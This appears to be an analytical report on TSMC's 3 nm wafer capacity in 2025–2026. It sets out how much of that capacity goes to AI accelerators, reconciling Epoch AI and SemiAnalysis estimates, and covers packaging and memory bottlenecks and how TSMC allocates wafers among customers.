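The plan has no firm schedule. Wei said TSMC would move as fast as it could, but that the timing depended on the market and on customers' demand. The total is more than four times TSMC's 2026 capital budget, so it will almost certainly take many years to spend. The total cannot be converted into a wafer count because TSMC has not said how it will divide the money between wafer fabs and packaging.

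Even with all these projects under way, TSMC does not know when supply will catch up with demand. 郑 reports that in October, Wei said the gap was still large and he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers were raising their forecasts while TSMC built more capacity.

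## How much of the capacity goes to AI chips

AI accelerators used 10–12% of the world's 3–5 nm wafers in 2025, according to Epoch AI. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimated that AI would take just under 60% of TSMC's N3 output that year. Both estimates could be right, because they cover different years, nodes and sets of chips. But Epoch AI's figure seems too low, judging by TSMC's revenue.

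### The move from N5 to N3

Most AI accelerators sold in 2025 used N5 or its 4 nm variants, and their successors use N3. Epoch AI and Chiam et al. list these nodes for the main chips.

| Designer | Established chips | Node | Newer chips | Node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Hopper, Blackwell | N5 family (4 nm) | Rubin | N3 |
| Google | TPU v6 | N5 | TPU v7, TPU v8 | N3 |
| Amazon | Trainium2 | N5 | Trainium3 | N3 |
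| AMD | MI350 | N3 | MI400 | N3 and N2 |

Google, Amazon and Nvidia moved to N3 for their new AI chips at almost the same time. Google had TPU v7 in production in 2025 and planned to make far more in 2026, for itself and for customers such as Anthropic. Amazon's Trainium3 wafers entered production in early 2026, ahead of a big rise in output in the second half, as Nvidia was ramping up Rubin. Nvidia also uses N3 for the chips around Rubin, including the Vera processor that works alongside the GPUs and the switch that connects them.

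Until then, N3 had mostly served phones and PCs. Apple uses it for iPhone and Mac processors, Qualcomm and MediaTek for phone chips, and Intel for PC processors. *Apple-TSMC* (Kundojjala, Wong and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Apple spent $24 billion at TSMC in 2025, or 20% of TSMC's revenue. Epoch AI thinks Apple probably used more N3 wafers that year than the four main accelerator designers combined.

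Epoch AI's figures imply that AI accelerators used about 400,000 N5 and N3 wafers in 2025. That equals nearly a third of TSMC's N3 output that year, so moving all of this demand to N3 would have strained N3 capacity even if AI demand had stopped growing. In June, TechNode (2026) reported that N3 capacity had reached 160,000–175,000 wafers a month and still fell short of orders. TSMC was planning to raise N3 prices by up to 15% in the second half of the year.

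### How Epoch AI counts the wafers

TSMC does not disclose how many wafers each customer gets, so Epoch AI works backwards from the number of accelerators:

wafers = units ÷ (chips per wafer × chip yield × packaging yield)

"Chips per wafer" here means complete accelerators. If a wafer has room for 60 dies (the individual pieces of silicon) and each accelerator needs two, the figure is 30. Chip yield is typically 50–85% at advanced nodes and lower for larger dies. The formula includes packaging yield because good dies are usually lost when a package fails.

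With a chip yield of 70% and a packaging yield of 95%, this wafer would give about 20 accelerators, and making a million accelerators would take about 50,000 wafers. With a chip yield of 50%, it would take about 70,000.

Epoch AI estimates unit sales for Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, partly from company revenue. It then adds unsold chips, such as the roughly 700,000 H200s that Nvidia reportedly had in stock at the end of 2025. Finally, it dates the wafers earlier than the sales, because a wafer leaves the fab weeks before the finished accelerator goes on sale.

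This last step explains most of the difference between Epoch AI's two results for 2025. In its detailed methodology, Epoch AI assumes a lag of ten weeks and gets a share of about 10% of world output, which was about 3.8 million wafers in 2025. In a shorter analysis, it assumes a lag of 16 weeks and gets about 12%. With the longer lag, the accelerators are compared with wafers made between September 2024 and August 2025, when output was lower, at about 3.4 million.

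Both results imply that the accelerators themselves used about 400,000 wafers. The two pages also treat unsold inventory differently, but this seems to have little effect on the total. The 400,000 wafers are about 12% of TSMC's N5 and N3 output in 2025.

### Why 12% and 60% are compatible

The estimate by Chiam and colleagues is for N3 alone in 2026, and it includes host processors and networking chips as well as accelerators. Epoch AI's estimate covers both N3 and N5.

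Counting only N3 wafers explains at most 19 percentage points of the difference. If all 400,000 wafers in Epoch AI's count had been N3 wafers, they would have made up 31% of TSMC's N3 output in 2025, compared with 12% of N5 and N3 output combined. The rest of the difference must come from growth in AI, the wider definition and differences between the two models, but it is unclear how much each contributes.

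AI's share of TSMC's whole business is much lower than its share of N3. N3 brought in 30% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026, so a 60% share of N3 for AI would be about 18% of wafer revenue if AI customers paid average prices. AI chips made on N5, including Blackwell, would add to that.

For 2027, Chiam and colleagues forecast that AI will take 86% of N3 output. That figure is less certain, because they published it a month before TSMC set out its plan for new N3 fabs, the first of which should open in the first half of 2027. The extra wafers would lower AI's share if phone and PC makers got most of them, but not if AI designers did.

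The forecast also assumes that phone makers will move to N2. *Cloud AI squeezes 2nm capacity, pressuring mobile SoCs* (Liu, 2026) reported in July that phone-chip designers were moving their flagship products to 2 nm, mainly to avoid the crowded 3 nm process and secure more supply.

TSMC's revenue has shifted in the same direction. According to TSMC, high-performance computing rose from 58% of revenue in 2025 to 66% in the second quarter of 2026, while smartphones fell from 29% to 22%. These figures cannot confirm the 60% estimate because they cover all nodes and include chips not used for AI, and because phone sales are seasonal.

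### A check against TSMC's revenue

TSMC attributed a high-teens percentage of its 2025 revenue to AI accelerators, which comes to roughly $22 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used $7.0 billion of logic wafers and $8.3 billion of CoWoS packaging, or $15.3 billion in total. By this report's own calculation, the first total is nearly $7 billion larger than the second.

Some of the gap comes from other customers. On its April call, TSMC defined AI accelerators as GPUs, custom AI chips and HBM controllers for data centres, whoever designs them. The four designers Epoch AI covers used about 87% of CoWoS capacity in 2025. If other AI designers had used the remaining 13% and a matching number of logic wafers, the total would rise to $17.6 billion. That is probably too high, because Epoch AI thinks some of the capacity was idle.

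Packaging could explain more of it. TSMC's advanced packaging brought in slightly over 10% of revenue, or a little more than $12 billion. Even if all of that came from accelerators, adding the four designers' $7.0 billion of wafers would bring the total to only about $19 billion.

Epoch AI may also have undercounted the wafers. It infers many of its unit sales figures from revenue and estimated prices, and it does not model Google's and Amazon's inventories. If yields were lower than it assumes, the same number of accelerators would have needed more wafers. TSMC may also charge AI customers more than Epoch AI assumes, and TSMC's accelerator revenue may include testing or dies made on older nodes.

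TSMC's figure gives a rough upper limit on AI's share of its wafers. If $8.3 billion of the $22 billion was for packaging and the rest was for N5 and N3 wafers at $17,500 each, accelerators used about 780,000 wafers, or 23% of TSMC's output on the two nodes. If packaging was $12 billion, the share was about 17%. The true figure for 2025 is therefore probably between 12% and 23%.

### Turning phone wafers into accelerators

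Since TSMC cannot quickly make many more N3 wafers, the main way for AI chip designers to get more is to take them from other customers. Chiam and colleagues think phones are the most likely source. They expected phone chips to use 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026, based on orders that assumed slight growth in phone sales. But rising memory prices were making phones more expensive, and there were already signs that sales would fall by more than 10%.

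Chiam and colleagues calculated how many extra accelerators TSMC could make with some of those wafers. The last two columns are alternatives, because TSMC can use each wafer only once.

| Share of phone wafers moved to AI | Wafers | Extra Rubin GPUs | Extra TPU v7s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22,000 | about 0.1 million | about 0.3 million |
| 25% | 109,000 | about 0.7 million | about 1.5 million |

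The 25% case implies about 14 TPU v7s per wafer, but only six or seven Rubins. Each Rubin has two very large compute dies, and about 60 dies of that size fit on a wafer. With die yields of 50–85% and an assumed packaging yield of 90%, Epoch AI's formula gives 14–23 Rubins per wafer. The die yield would have to be about 24% to get only six or seven.

Chiam and colleagues may have included the other N3 chips that each Rubin needs, such as its share of a Vera processor and of the network switches. They may also have assumed poor yields early in Rubin's production. Public information isn't enough to explain the difference. At 14–23 Rubins per wafer, the 25% case would give 1.5–2.5 million extra GPUs instead of 0.7 million.

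In either case, the extra chips would take about five months to arrive. TSMC cannot turn a half-finished phone wafer into a Rubin wafer, so it would have to start new Rubin wafers. These would spend about three months in the fab, and packaging and testing would take roughly another ten weeks.

### Why more wafers may not mean more accelerators

An accelerator needs logic dies, high-bandwidth memory and CoWoS packaging, and the scarcest of the three limits output. If designers have enough wafers for 1.2 million accelerators, enough packaging for 1.1 million and enough memory for 1 million, they can make 1 million, and extra wafers would not increase that number.

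Wafers were not the main limit in 2025. The table shows how much of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM the four designers used, according to Epoch AI.

| Quarter | Share of CoWoS capacity | Share of HBM, by value |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 98% | 64% |
| First quarter of 2025 | 99% | 85% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 84% | 97% |

Packaging became less scarce because TSMC raised CoWoS capacity from about 39,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to about 66,000 a year later. These are the wafers on which TSMC assembles packages, not logic wafers. Memory, however, became scarcer as each accelerator used more of it. Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, has 288 GB of HBM, compared with 80 GB for the older H100.

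In January 2026, Wei told investors that the bottleneck was TSMC's wafer supply. Chiam and colleagues agreed in March and described CoWoS packaging as "tight but easing". They argued that TSMC had no reason to build packaging lines for wafers it could not make.

On TSMC's July call, Wei said packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". In September, Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that all three were still in short supply. The wafer shortage seems to have added to the packaging shortage rather than replaced it.

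Designers can get some packaging from companies other than TSMC. Nvidia has used the packaging company Amkor for some of its H200s, and Google and Amazon are adopting Intel's rival technology, EMIB, to different degrees. Wei welcomed such alternatives in July because they would help TSMC sell more wafers.

Memory may be harder to find. Each bit of HBM takes up about three times as much wafer capacity as a bit of ordinary memory, and Chiam and colleagues expect the ratio to approach four with the next generation. Ordinary memory has also become so profitable that manufacturers have less reason to switch to HBM unless AI chip designers pay more.

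Assuming 288 GB each, the 0.7 million extra Rubins in the 25% case would add about 5% to the HBM demand that Chiam and colleagues expected from the whole industry in 2026. If the same wafers gave 1.5–2.5 million Rubins, they would add 10–17%. An extra 5% might be manageable, but 17% would be very difficult to supply when four designers were already using nearly all the HBM available.

### Who gets the wafers

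Chiam and colleagues call TSMC a "kingmaker" among the customers competing for N3 and say it is clearly prioritizing AI customers over consumer electronics in 2026. AI chips tend to be larger and need more complex packaging, so they sell for more. AI has also driven most of TSMC's growth, and the AI labs' long-term commitments make future demand easier to predict.

Wei said on TSMC's April call that although capacity was tight, "we do not pick-and-choose or play favorites among our customers". In January he had said that TSMC still had to supply many wafers to makers of high-end phones, whose demand remained strong.

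TSMC has to ration its wafers, and its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in July that it was working with customers to allocate supply among CPUs, GPUs and other AI processors. TSMC could instead raise prices until demand matched supply, but Wei said its customers could not survive a sudden fourfold or fivefold increase.

TSMC's restraint on prices probably helps phone makers more than AI designers. Epoch AI estimates that AI designers spent $52.1 billion on chip components in 2025, of which logic wafers made up only about 13%, so a 15% rise in wafer prices would add about 2% to their component costs. If TSMC sold its N3 wafers to the highest bidders, AI designers could probably outbid most phone makers.

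Chen's supply-chain sources say that Nvidia and Apple still dominate TSMC's advanced capacity. Apple mainly needs chips for phones and computers, so the reported allocations do not show a simple preference for AI. Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna Labs, gained N3 capacity after it sent more AI chip designs to be manufactured, which suggests that TSMC was responding to demand rather than favoring a particular company.

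To settle the dispute, outsiders would need to compare what each customer requested with what it received, but TSMC publishes neither figure. Even if TSMC applies the same rules to everyone, it decides how much of each customer's forecast to believe, which gives it considerable influence over which customers can grow.
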